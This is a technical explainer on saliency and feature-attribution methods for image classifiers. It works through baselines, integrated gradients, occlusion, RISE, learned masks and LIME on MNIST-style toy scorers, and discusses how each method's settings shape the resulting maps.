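With any of these methods, a pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline gets a weight of exactly zero, however large its gradient. Integrated gradients multiplies by x_i − x′_i, which is zero, and in a Shapley calculation, switching the pixel to its baseline value changes nothing.

With a black baseline, at least 384 of the 784 pixels in every MNIST image get a contribution of zero, regardless of what the network computes. The highlights can only fall on ink, so a viewer could easily conclude that the network ignores the space around the strokes, even if its score depends on that space. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) calls this problem "baseline blindness".

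With a black baseline, ink in the wrong place does get a weight. Suppose the 4 has a small hook that fills a fifth of the gap, so C = 0.2. The score falls to 2.4, and the gap's weight is −0.6. Similarly, in the MNIST figures of Dhurandhar and colleagues, LRP gives negative weight to a small curve at the upper left of a 4 that bends to the right, towards closing the top. If the writer had left out the curve, the same pixels would have got zero, so a black baseline can't show that an empty gap counts in favour of a 4.

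One remedy is to average over many baselines. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* proposes images of random noise centred on mid-grey. Expected gradients, a method reviewed in *FRInGe* (2026), usually draws its baselines from the data. For a linear scorer, averaging the results over many baselines is the same as using the average baseline, so noise centred on mid-grey gives scorer one the weights (1, 0.5, 1.5). If the baselines are equal numbers of 4s and 9s, the average has both strokes and half a gap, and the weights are (0, 0, 1.5). Averaging makes the result depend less on any single image and lets blank pixels receive credit, but the credit still depends on which images the user averages over.

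### Searching for the missing ink

Dhurandhar and colleagues take a different approach to blank pixels. They search for a "pertinent negative", the smallest addition of ink that would change the classifier's answer. The search looks for an addition δ, restricted to the blank parts of the image x, that minimises

c·f(x, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂².

The term f is high as long as the original digit still has the highest score. The next two terms keep the addition faint and confined to few pixels. AE is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses digits and rebuilds them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the last term pushes the search towards images that still look like digits. The constants c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms.

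The search was tested on a convolutional network with 99.4% accuracy on MNIST. It found a horizontal line that turned a 4 into a 9, and added ink that turned a 7 into a 9. The 4 shows the same gap as scorer one, this time in a trained network. The added strokes were more pronounced with the autoencoder than without it.

Dhurandhar and colleagues report that adding the pertinent negative changed the predicted class in 100% of cases. The procedure selects its final answer from additions that have already changed the class. The result therefore confirms that the search succeeded, but it is little evidence about whether the added stroke is a good explanation.

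A pertinent negative also doesn't divide the score among individual pixels. It identifies a set of blank pixels that together preserve the label, and it usually concerns only the digit that the image could most easily be changed into. For a 4, it shows the blank space that distinguishes it from a 9 but not the blank space that distinguishes it from a 6.

### Comparing pixel values across classes

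*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, from November 2025, dispenses with the baseline image. Its method, DFAX, takes a collection of images that the classifier has already labelled. For each pixel s of the image under study, it computes

w_s = p(x_s | same predicted class) − p(x_s | all other classes),

where p is an estimate of how common the pixel's value is among the images in each group. If pixels could only be black or white, and a pixel in the gap were black in 95% of 4s and 60% of other digits, its weight for a 4 with an open top would be 0.35. A black pixel can therefore score as high as a white one.

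When Li and Ting, who developed DFAX, displayed the 100 highest-weighted pixels for several digits, many were in the background, including the hollow centre of a 0, the empty space beside a 1, the area to the left of a 3 (where an 8 has ink) and areas within and around a 9. DFAX did well on a deletion test, which replaces the highest-weighted pixels first and tracks the probability of the predicted class, with a lower average being better. On 100 MNIST digits, with a network that was 99% accurate, its average probability was 0.16, compared with 0.46 for the best of the five rival explainers and 0.48 for SHAP. The rivals all treat the classifier as a black box, and integrated gradients was not among them.

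DFAX's main weakness is that it never runs the classifier on a changed image. It uses only the predicted labels, so two classifiers that label the collection identically get identical maps, even if one depends on the gap and the other on the crossbar. It also evaluates each pixel separately, so it would miss evidence that lies in a combination of pixels. Li and Ting suggest that users can replace the predictions with the true labels to explain the data without a classifier. On MNIST, the two versions are nearly the same for a classifier with 99% accuracy. The highlighted background pixels are good evidence that blank areas distinguish the digits, but much weaker evidence that a particular network uses those areas.

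### From one digit to another

The baseline can also be a different digit. If we explain a 4 by comparing it with a 9, scorer one gives (0, 0, 3), because the digits differ only in the gap. A white baseline gives the same weights, but a 9 is the kind of image the network saw in training, and people might actually ask why an image is a 4 and not a 9. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) applies this approach to microscope slides of tissue, explaining tumour slides with patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline. Handwritten digits are harder to use this way because they are difficult to align. A real 4 and a real 9 also differ in slant, size and thickness, so many pixels differ for reasons unrelated to the label.

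Shrikumar and colleagues ran an early digit-to-digit experiment in which they kept the black baseline and compared the classes. They trained a convolutional network to 99.2% accuracy and tried to turn 8s into 3s or 6s by erasing pixels. For each pixel, they subtracted its contribution to the target class from its contribution to the 8. They erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and measured how far the log-odds between the two classes shifted towards the target. With softmax, these log-odds are the difference between the two classes' raw scores.

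Over 1,000 test images, DeepLIFT changed the log-odds most when it used a refined rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately. Guided backpropagation did poorly. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, and using 10 points instead of 5 made little difference. Shrikumar and colleagues take this as a sign that saturation is uncommon on MNIST.

The experiment suits a black baseline because turning an 8 into a 3 roughly means erasing its left-hand arcs, and a method that scores only inked pixels can find the ones to erase. Turning a 3 into an 8, or a 4 into a 9, would require adding ink at pixels that all of these maps set to zero.

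Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, used a real 1 as the baseline and a real 7 as the image to explain. Their network, a ResNet-18, had a test accuracy of 99.7%. They divided the rise in the score for "7" among the 109 pixels that differed noticeably between the two digits. To do this, they estimated ordinary Shapley values, which switch each pixel in one step, and a variant that switches each pixel in ten small steps. The variant approaches integrated gradients as the steps become finer. Both methods gave most of the positive weight to the 7's top bar and the hook at its upper right, where the 1 is blank.

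To test the rankings, Belahcen and Mussard copied pixels from the 7 into the 1, in order of weight, until the network's probability for "7" reached 0.5. This took 4 pixels with the small-step variant and 5 with ordinary Shapley values. It took 14 when they started with the pixels that differed most in brightness. Reaching 0.9 took 6, 6 and 21 pixels, respectively.

The Shapley rankings had an advantage in this comparison because they were computed by swapping these same pixels and measuring the same network's output, while the brightness ranking didn't use the network. The pixel counts come from a single pair of digits, so the difference between 4 and 5 means little. Averaged over 200 pairs, each matching a 1 with its nearest 7, the maps again concentrated on the top bar and the hook, which is better evidence that the pattern is general. It's odd that four pixels are enough, since a 1 with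 four pixels from a 7 would still look to a person like a slightly damaged 1. The test may therefore show more about how the network handles strange mixtures than about how it recognises a 7.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that the choice of baseline can change a map even when the user changes nothing deliberately. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST with pixel values from 0 (background) to 1 (full ink). They then made a second network for images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the background was −1 and full ink 0.

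The second network has the same filters or connection weights as the first, and only the constants in its first layer differ. If a unit in the first network computes w·x + b, its counterpart receives the shifted image x + m and computes

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b.

The shift cancels in the first layer, and everything after that is identical. Both networks had an accuracy of 98.3% and gave the same predictions.

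Gradient maps and guided backpropagation maps were also the same for both networks. Maps from gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros differed between them. Integrated gradients gave the same maps for both networks when Kindermans and colleagues filled the baseline image with the lowest pixel value in the data, which was 0 for the first network and −1 for the second.

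In scorer one, a 4 has A = B = 0 and C = −1 after the shift. The formula is still 2A + B − 3C because the constants happen to cancel, but gradient times input now gives (0, 0, 3) instead of (2, 1, 0). The map changed because the baseline, an image of zeros, was black before the shift and is white after it.

Kindermans and colleagues then used shifts that varied from pixel to pixel. With a checkerboard pattern, integrated gradients failed with the lowest-value baseline too, because a uniform image no longer corresponded to a blank one. They also used a drawing of a cat to construct a shift that would make gradient times input display the cat. The maps showed a cat as the explanation for a digit, though the network's predictions did not change. Only PatternAttribution, which takes its reference from how pixel values vary together in the data, was unaffected by all these shifts.

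*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) replies that the comparison is unfair because the lowest-value baseline shifts with the data, while the baseline of zeros stays fixed as the image and the network both change. In the paper's experiment, applying the same uniform shift to the baseline of zeros restored the original map.

The algebra supports this reply, including for uneven shifts. If m is added to both the image and the baseline, the difference x − x′ stays the same, and the second network's gradients along the shifted path equal the first network's gradients along the original path. Every weight is therefore identical, including for the checkerboard and the cat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already proved a more general version, which covers changes of scale, for the economic cost-sharing methods behind integrated gradients and Shapley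 values. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) illustrates the principle with temperature, which should get the same weight in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The reply succeeds as a defence of integrated gradients, because the experiment shows only that "use zeros" and "use the lowest value" are bad rules for choosing a baseline, not that the formula is inconsistent. But a user has to know the shift to move the baseline correctly. Zero is a common default, and ordinary preprocessing changes its meaning. Many programs subtract the average pixel value before training, which is about 0.13 for MNIST on a scale from 0 to 1. An image of zeros is then dark grey, and blank pixels that would have got no weight from a black baseline can get some. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a person would notice the cat in an image, but might not notice the equivalent in audio.

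Moving the baseline with the image keeps the contributions unchanged, whether or not the baseline was a good choice. In scorer one, they stay at (2, 1, 0) for the black baseline and (0, 0, 3) for the white baseline under any shift. The user still has to decide whether to compare the 4 with a blank page or with a 9.

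## Removing pixels and watching the score

The most direct way to find out whether a classifier depends on part of an image is to cover that part and run the classifier again. The importance of a set of pixels R is then the drop in the score,

w_R = S_c(x) − S_c(x with R replaced),

where the replacement, or fill, might be black, grey or a blur. A positive weight means that the pixels supported the class, and a negative one means that the score rose without them. The calculation needs only scores, not gradients.

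Scorer one computes 2A + B − 3C, which gives an image of a 4 a score of 3. Blackening the upright lowers the score to 1, and blackening the crossbar lowers it to 2. Blackening the gap changes nothing because it is already black. These drops give weights of (2, 1, 0), the same as the contributions measured from a black baseline. Filling with white instead gives (0, 0, 3). For any linear scorer, removing pixels gives the same weights as dividing up the score when the fill matches the baseline.

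In scorer two, min(1, A + B), removing either stroke alone leaves the score at 1, so each gets a weight of 0, but removing both lowers the score to 0. An explainer that removes one stroke at a time would therefore show a blank map for a digit whose score depends entirely on its strokes. With min(A, B), by contrast, removing either stroke lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each gets a weight of 1, and the weights add up to twice the score.

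### A sliding patch

Occlusion means covering part of the image with a square patch, moving the patch a few pixels at a time across the whole image, and recording the classifier's score at each position. Zeiler and Fergus used it to check whether their network was recognising objects or their surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the top label stayed "pomeranian" for most patch positions. When the patch hid the dog's face but not the ball, the label changed to "tennis ball".

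In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) ran occlusion as a comparison method, moving a 64 by 64 pixel patch across 224 by 224 photographs 8 pixels at a time. That makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs of the classifier. The equivalent on an MNIST digit is an 8 by 8 patch moved one pixel at a time. Like a Grad-CAM cell, this patch can cover the gap at the top of a 4 together with parts of the neighbouring strokes, so the map can't separate their effects on the score.

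A smaller patch gives a finer map but may miss large features. Selvaraju and colleagues tried six patch sizes from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels on a photograph and judged 35 by 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran a cleaner test in *SAM*, using a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps because enough of the ball remained visible. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball.

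The maps are blank for the same reason as with scorer two. Each part of the large ball is redundant given the rest, so removing any one part barely changes the score. Enlarging the patch helps only if the redundant parts are next to each other. If a network can recognise an 8 from either loop, a patch has to cover much of the digit before the score changes.

### Random masks

RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, hides many parts of the image at once. It starts with a 7 by 7 grid and keeps each cell visible with probability 0.5. It enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, using interpolation so that the cells have soft edges, and crops it at a random offset. It then multiplies the image by this mask, which dims the hidden areas to black, and records the probability of the class. After N masks, the weight of pixel i is

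w_i = (1 / (N p)) Σ_k f(x ⊙ M_k) M_k(i),

where p is the share of the grid that stays visible on average, M_k(i) is 1 if mask k leaves the pixel visible and 0 if it hides it, and f is the classifier's score for the masked image. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, a deeper network. They masked cells and not single pixels because scattered changes to pixels can make a network's scores erratic, and because there are far too many pixel masks to sample well.

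As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes, if we ignore the soft edges, a pixel's weight is the average score over the masks that leave it visible. Because this is an average score and not a drop in the score, even a pixel that doesn't affect the score gets a positive weight. Suppose that masks hide the three parts of scorer one independently, each half the time. For a 4, the average score is 2.5 when the upright is visible, 2 when the crossbar is visible and 1.5 when the gap is visible. Blank corner pixels also get 1.5, so on a colour scale that starts at zero, they would be 60% as strong as the upright. Subtracting each part's average score when hidden from its average when visible recovers (2, 1, 0).

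Scorer two shows the advantage of hiding several parts of an image together. The score is always 1 when a given stroke is visible and averages 0.5 when it is hidden, because the other stroke is then visible half the time. The difference is 0.5 for each stroke, the same as its Shapley value, whereas removing either stroke alone did not change the score.

This depends on how much of the image the masks hide. If they leave 90% visible, a hidden stroke's partner is nearly always visible to replace it, so the difference shrinks to 0.1. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) recommends leaving 20% to 50% of the image visible, based on experiments on photographs. Much lower values waste runs because some masks hide the whole image. This happens with more than one mask in ten on a 4 by 4 grid with 12.5% of cells visible.

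### Credit by coincidence

RISE can only use a sample of the possible masks, so a region that doesn't affect the score may, by chance, be visible mostly when a region that does affect it is visible. In the following example, the score is 1 whenever the upright is visible and 0 otherwise. The corner and the edge are blank and have no effect on the score.

| Mask | Upright | Corner | Edge | Score |
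|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | visible | visible | hidden | 1 |
| 2 | visible | visible | visible | 1 |
| 3 | hidden | hidden | visible | 0 |
| 4 | hidden | hidden | hidden | 0 |
| RISE weight | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | |

The corner gets as much weight as the upright because each of these four masks either shows both or hides both. With unlimited masks, the corner would get 0.5, like the edge. Each other cell has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the upright in all four masks, so on a 7 by 7 grid we would expect about three of the other 48 cells to match.

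With 4,000 masks, a perfect match is practically impossible, but smaller coincidences still occur, so the weights of the useless cells would scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.014. This scatter is negligible compared with an upright's weight of 1, but it could hide the effect of a cell that changes the score by only one or two hundredths. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that some of their maps have a noisy background, partly for this reason.

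Sakowicz demonstrates "saliency misattribution" on a picture with a dog in one region, a cat in another and nothing relevant in a third. As the share of the image left visible rose to 90%, the empty region's weight for "dog" approached that of the dog's region. The weight of the cat's region stayed lower, because a visible cat lowers the probability of "dog". Using more masks reduces the misattribution that comes from coincidence, as Sakowicz says, but part of the effect is built into the formula. In the table's example with 90% visibility, the corner's weight would settle at 0.9, against 1 for the upright, however many masks we used.

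The grid can also cut a feature in two. In a photograph of several goldfish, Sakowicz placed a cell boundary across the fish with the highest weight, and a different fish then had the highest weight. RISE's random offsets reduce this problem by moving the boundaries from mask to mask.

### Learned masks

Instead of trying masks at random, an explainer can search for one that works. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest deletion that destroys the classifier's score. Their mask m has a value for each pixel, from 1 (keep) to 0 (delete), and the search minimises

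λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m)),

where Φ(x; m) is the image after deletion and f_c is the probability of the class. The first term is the total amount deleted, and the size penalty λ sets its price. The search repeatedly computes the gradient of this expression with respect to the mask and adjusts the mask accordingly. The method therefore needs a classifier with gradients, despite the "black boxes" in the title.

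The size penalty acts much like a threshold. Suppose the upright and crossbar in scorer one have equal areas, and deleting either adds a penalty of λ. If λ is below 1, the best mask deletes both strokes. If λ is between 1 and 2, it deletes only the upright, and above 2 it deletes nothing. A user who sees only the mask can't tell whether the crossbar is missing from it because the crossbar doesn't affect the classifier's score or because λ was 1.5.

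The basic search tends to find masks that make the network fail by adding artificial shapes to the image. One such mask, with a constant fill, left a pole in place and drew sharp shapes in the sky. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi added a penalty for abrupt changes in the mask, shifted the image by a few random pixels at each step, and learned a coarse 28 by 28 mask that they enlarged eightfold. Their standard settings were a size penalty of 0.0001, a smoothness penalty of 0.01, 300 steps, and a blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels as the fill. On MNIST, a 28 by 28 mask would have one value per pixel, so the grid would have to be much coarser to give the same protection.

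One learned mask for "chocolate sauce" covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi blurred each object by hand, and blurring the spoon lowered the class probability more. Some of the training images they looked through for that class also seemed to contain more spoons than jars. The blurring makes this example more convincing than a map alone because it tests the surprising highlight directly.

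Other masks may depend on when the search stopped. Bansal and colleagues compared the standard 300 steps with 10, 150 and 450, and the maps for ordinary networks varied greatly. Changing the blur radius or the random starting mask also changed the maps.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi dropped the size penalty in a later version, *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019). They argued that score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so a particular trade-off between them can't be interpreted. Instead, the user fixes the area, and the search finds the smooth mask of that area that keeps the raw score as high as possible when everything outside it is blurred. To hold the area fixed, the software sorts the mask's values and penalises any difference from a list of ones and zeros in which the share of ones equals the chosen area.

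Fong and colleagues ran this for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, with 1,600 steps each, and selected the smallest area whose score matched that of the full photograph. For 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards that size. In one example, keeping about 15% of the photograph gave a higher score than keeping all of it, so some of what the mask blurred had been lowering the score. The fixed area is easier to interpret than λ, but the user still chooses how much to show. On MNIST, a 5% mask has to keep 39 pixels even if the evidence occupies only 20.

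### Necessary and sufficient pixels

Searching for the smallest deletion that destroys the score leads to a different map than searching for the smallest part that preserves it. Pixels are necessary if removing them lowers the score, and sufficient if keeping only them preserves it. In scorer two, neither stroke is necessary, but each is sufficient on its own. The first search therefore has to remove both strokes, while the second keeps just one, chosen arbitrarily. Both maps are correct, but a viewer of the second might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the other stroke.

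Which pixels are sufficient also depends on the fill color. In scorer one, a black fill supplies the gap in a 4, so only the two strokes must be kept to preserve its score of 3. A white fill supplies the strokes instead, so keeping the gap alone is sufficient.

In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues credit Brandon Carter and colleagues with formalising this idea in 2019 as "sufficient input subsets", minimal sets of features that preserve a prediction. This definition needs a threshold for what counts as preserved. For scorer one with a black fill, the upright alone meets a threshold of 2, but a threshold of 2.5 also requires the crossbar.

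SEAMS, a method Trędowicz and colleagues published in July 2026, searches for a sufficient set of pixels without a fixed threshold. It keeps the pixels that the mask selects and replaces the rest with a mixture of a heavy blur and a distorted copy of the same photograph. The search minimises the squared difference between the network's output for this composite and its output for the original, plus a penalty on the share of the image kept. It normally runs for 2,000 steps, with four new distorted copies at each step to keep the mask from depending on a particular fill.

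To compare SEAMS with other explainers, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the 10% of pixels that each method ranked highest and estimated the rest from neighbouring pixels, with some added noise. With the SEAMS pixels, two vision transformers gave the correct class average probabilities of 74.2% and 76.3%. The next best method, DAVE, reached 56.4% and 58.9%, and integrated gradients reached 51.0% and 49.6%. The test favours SEAMS because it selects pixels that are sufficient for the prediction, while integrated gradients divides the score among the pixels.

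The masks behaved as we would expect from scorer two. In photographs with several objects of the same class, such as a basket of strawberries, SEAMS often kept only one or a few of them. Different networks also selected different pixels. The masks for a small transformer and a small convolutional network had an average IoU (the area they shared divided by the area they covered together) of 0.13, compared with about 0.6 for repeated runs on the same network. We therefore shouldn't read a sufficient set as the set of pixels that identify the object in general.

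### Lost evidence or a strange image?

All these methods run the classifier on altered images, which may resemble nothing in its training data. If a grey square covers part of a photograph, the score might fall because the square hid evidence or because the picture is unlike those the classifier was trained on, and the drop alone doesn't show which. An alteration can also create false evidence. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a classifier may label an oval region revealed on a plain background "balloon".

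Occlusion includes a partial control because the same grey square also slides over the background. If the square lowered the score only because it looks unusual, it should do so everywhere. In Zeiler and Fergus's examples, the probability fell sharply mainly when the square covered the object. But the square may lower the score more there because its edges cut across the object's contours and create new corners, rather than because it hides evidence.

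Blurring the region is a common way to avoid sharp edges, but it may not remove the evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that good classifiers can often make up for a small blurred region using its surroundings and the coarse detail that remains. Trędowicz and colleagues compared blurred and grey fills on ten photographs, using masks that kept an average of 1.7% of the image. The average probability of the class was 0.934 when the rest of the image was blurred and 0.682 when it was grey. For a photograph of a spaniel, the two values were 0.932 and 0.341.

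They attribute the difference to the coarse context in the blur, which the masks had relied on during the search. That is plausible, but the same numbers would appear if grey backgrounds disrupted the network's predictions. Either way, it would be misleading to say that 1.7% of the pixels were enough by themselves.

A stronger test is whether a mask found with one fill also works with others. Fong and Vedaldi simplified masks learned with blur and applied them to 5,000 photographs using blur, noise and a constant colour. All three fills lowered the probability quickly as the masks grew, so the masks are unlikely to have depended on a quirk of one fill. However, any mask that covers most of an object would probably pass this test.

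Filling the gap with plausible content makes the image less strange, but it may restore what the explainer removed. Trędowicz and colleagues tested this by keeping a random 10% of the pixels and estimating the rest from them. A small transformer gave the correct class an average probability of 51.6%, compared with 58.8% for the pixels that SEAMS chose and 28.3% for those that integrated gradients ranked highest. The random pixels did well because they were spread evenly enough for the filler to reconstruct much of the photograph. The gap between SEAMS and the random pixels was wider for a convolutional network, at 67.7% to 43.9%. A high score in this test therefore partly reflects how easily the filler can rebuild the image from the chosen pixels.

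A filler that had learned to complete digits would have the unusual benefit of being able to test blank space. Suppose it sees a 4 with the gap at the top covered, and draws an open top half the time and a closed one otherwise. The average score in scorer one falls from 3 to 1.5, so the gap gets a weight of 1.5. If the middle of the upright stroke were covered instead, the same filler would redraw it almost every time. That part of the stroke would get almost no weight, even if the classifier depended on it, because the weight measures what a region adds to what the rest of the image already implies.

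The classifier's developers could also train it on images with random parts covered, so that covered images are no longer unfamiliar. This removes much of the objection, but only for the newly trained classifier. Training with missing parts favors networks that use several redundant features. Because the new classifier may therefore depend on different pixels from the original, its saliency map is weak evidence about the original.

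### Black patches on digits

The objection is weaker for MNIST than for photographs if the fill is black. A black patch on the background changes nothing, and a black patch on a stroke leaves a break like one a dry pen might leave, so neither adds a new colour or texture. A mid-grey square would be much stranger, since grey in MNIST occurs mainly along the edges of strokes.

Black patches cause a different problem on digits because erasing ink can produce another valid digit. Erasing the closed top of a 9 leaves a 4, and scorer one's score for "4" rises from 0 to 3. The network may be correctly classifying a new digit rather than being confused by a strange image. If the score is a probability, part of any drop in the original digit's probability can therefore come from evidence the erasure created for another digit, not from evidence it removed.

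Large deletions also produce unusual images, even when the removed pixels are replaced with black. A RISE mask that hides half of a 4 may leave three disconnected fragments. One that hides all the ink leaves an empty image, which has no correct label, but the network still divides its probability among the ten digits. If it gives an empty image a probability of 0.6 for "1", a map explaining "1" will have high RISE weights everywhere, and a search for the smallest sufficient set may keep no pixels.

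## How LIME gives weights to regions of an image

Like the removal methods, LIME hides parts of an image and records the classifier's scores, but it then fits a linear model to the results. This model predicts the score from which segments are visible, and its coefficients become the segments' weights. LIME is widely used, and Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025.

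Most people use the Python package that Ribeiro released with the method. For one image, its code does the following:

1. It cuts the image into d segments, using a clustering algorithm called quickshift unless the user supplies another.
2. It prepares a fill colour for each segment.
3. It draws 1,000 rows of d random zeros and ones, each with probability 0.5, and then sets the whole first row to ones.
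4. It turns each row into an altered image, or sample. A one keeps the segment and a zero replaces it with the fill, so the first sample is the original image.
5. It runs the classifier on the samples and stores the class probabilities.
6. It gives each sample a closeness between 0 and 1, which is higher when more of the image is visible.
7. It fits a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

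The last step chooses the weights w_j and a constant b to minimise

Σ_i π_i (y_i − b − Σ_j w_j z_ij)² + λ Σ_j w_j²,

where y_i is the probability of the class for sample i, z_ij is 1 if segment j is visible in that sample, and π_i is the sample's closeness. The penalty λ is 1, which with 1,000 samples shrinks the weights by only about 1%. By default, the code repeats the regression for each of the five most probable classes, using the same samples. It also returns R², the share of the variation in the probabilities that the linear model reproduces.

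The package differs from the method in the 2016 paper. Ribeiro and colleagues described greying out the hidden segments, drawing the number of visible segments at random first, and measuring closeness by Euclidean distance. They selected a limited number of segments before fitting the weights. Other researchers also change the settings. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), for example, keeps each segment with probability 0.7, fills the others with the image's average colour and uses 1,200 samples. Two papers that report "LIME" weights may therefore have computed quite different things.

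### How local the samples are

The L in LIME stands for "local", and closeness is supposed to make the linear model fit best near the original image. The package measures the cosine distance between a sample's row and a row of ones. This distance depends only on the share of segments still visible:

D = 1 − √(share visible), π = exp(−D² / (2 × 0.25²)),

where 0.25 is the default kernel width. If half the segments are hidden, D is 1 − 0.707 = 0.293 and the closeness is exp(−0.69), or about 0.50. A sample with a tenth of its segments hidden gets 0.98, and one with three quarters hidden gets 0.14.

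A sample with half the image hidden therefore still counts half as much as the original. Nearly all samples have about half their segments hidden, because each segment is hidden with probability 0.5. With 50 segments, about 97% of samples hide between 18 and 32 of them. The chance that a sample hides five or fewer is about two in a billion, so the only sample near the original is the original itself. Weighting these samples by closeness has only about the same effect as raising each segment's chance of being visible from 50% to 52%.

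Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, describe the opposite problem. They argue that closeness values are so tiny that the ridge penalty dominates and the results become unstable. On 100 ImageNet photographs, they found that the top 20 segments from runs with different random seeds had an overlap (intersection over union) of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. Their formula uses Euclidean distance, which gives a sample with 10 of 20 segments hidden a closeness of about 10⁻⁷⁰. With the package's cosine distance, the same sample has a closeness of 0.50. Tiny closeness values are therefore a serious problem for anyone using a Euclidean version with a narrow kernel, but they can't cause instability in the package's default version.

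Their other objection, that the samples are far from the image, does apply to the package. Tan and colleagues suggest adding mild random noise to the image instead of hiding segments, which also removes the need for a fill colour. The result is close to SmoothGrad, which they show is a special case of their framework. Like SmoothGrad, it gives both strokes weights near zero in scorer two, min(1, A + B), even though the score depends on them. LIME's distant samples do reveal this dependence. Whether a wide neighbourhood is a flaw depends on whether the user wants to know how the score responds to small changes in the image or to the removal of large parts of it.

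### What a coefficient measures

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out the weights that the regression approaches as the number of samples grows. The general formula is complicated, but it becomes simple when the kernel is very wide, so that all samples count equally, and the penalty is negligible:

w_j = 2 × (average score when segment j is visible − average score overall).

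Each segment is visible half the time, so the overall average is midway between the average with the segment visible and the average with it hidden. The weight is therefore the average with the segment visible minus the average with it hidden. The same subtraction recovers scorer one's strokes from RISE's averages. The formula is also a good approximation for the package, because the default closeness values have little effect.

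For scorer two with a black fill, the difference is 0.5 for each stroke, as it was with RISE's masks. The linear model predicts 0.25 for an image with no strokes, 0.75 with one stroke and 1.25 with both, while the true scores are 0, 1 and 1, giving an R² of 0.67. The weights are reasonable even though the model's prediction for the original image is 25% too high.

The weights are in the units of the classifier's output, which is normally a probability. For example, suppose the classifier uses scorer one, 2A + B − 3C, and the only other class is 9, with a raw score fixed at zero. With a black fill, the weights for a 4 are (2, 1, 0) if LIME fits the raw score and about (0.30, 0.15, 0) if it fits the probability. The second set is smaller because the probability ranges only from 0.5 with no strokes to 0.95 with both.

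Garreau and Mardaoui also studied a "shape detector", which returns 1 if every pixel in a chosen shape is brighter than a cut-off and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one segment, that segment gets a weight of 1 and all the others get 0. If the shape spans p segments, each gets about

1 / 2^(p−1).

This is because hiding any of the p segments destroys the shape, so the detector returns 0. When a given segment is visible, the detector returns 1 only if the other p − 1 are visible too, which happens with probability 1/2^(p−1).

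Garreau and Mardaoui describe this as dividing the importance evenly between the segments. The weights are equal, but they don't generally add up to 1. Two segments get 0.5 each, three get 0.25 each (0.75 in total), and five get about 0.06 each (0.31 in total). A stroke can look unimportant just because the segmentation cut it into many pieces. This happens even if only a small part of the shape falls into another segment. The effect also depends on how often segments are visible. If each is visible with probability 0.7, a shape that spans three segments gives each a weight of about 0.49 instead of 0.25.

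Garreau and Mardaoui tested these predictions by running LIME five times on an MNIST digit, with a black fill and 1,000 samples, and the weights matched closely. Their theorem on how many samples guarantee a stable result is much less useful, because the number grows with the seventh power of the number of segments and includes a factor of exp(4/width²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width.

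They found that for smooth classifiers, a segment's LIME weight should resemble the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, with the filled image as the baseline. The two are identical for linear scorers. The five highest-weighted segments from the two methods had an average overlap of 0.99 for a small network on CIFAR-10, 0.71 for a 12-layer network, and 0.35 for InceptionV3 on large photographs, compared with about 0.05 for a random choice of segments.

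The link between LIME and integrated gradients does not hold for random forests. Their scores change only in jumps, so their integrated gradients are zero. LIME can still give a segment a nonzero weight, because hiding the segment can move many pixels across the trees' cut-offs and so change the score.

### The fill colour

The package's code fills each hidden segment with that segment's own mean colour, as *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) also states, although the documentation says it uses the mean colour of the whole image. The difference is large for digits, because a segment of solid ink or blank black background is already its mean colour throughout, so hiding it changes nothing.

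For a linear scorer, Garreau and Mardaoui proved that a segment's weight is

w_j = Σ_u λ_u (x_u − fill_u),

where u runs over the segment's pixels, λ_u is the pixel's coefficient in the scorer and x_u is its value. The kernel width does not appear in the formula. Applied to scorer one and an image of a 4, with one uniform segment for each measurement, it gives the following weights.

| Fill | Upright | Crossbar | Gap |
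|---|---|---|---|
| Segment's own mean (the code's default) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Image's mean, about 0.13 (the documentation) | 1.74 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Black | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

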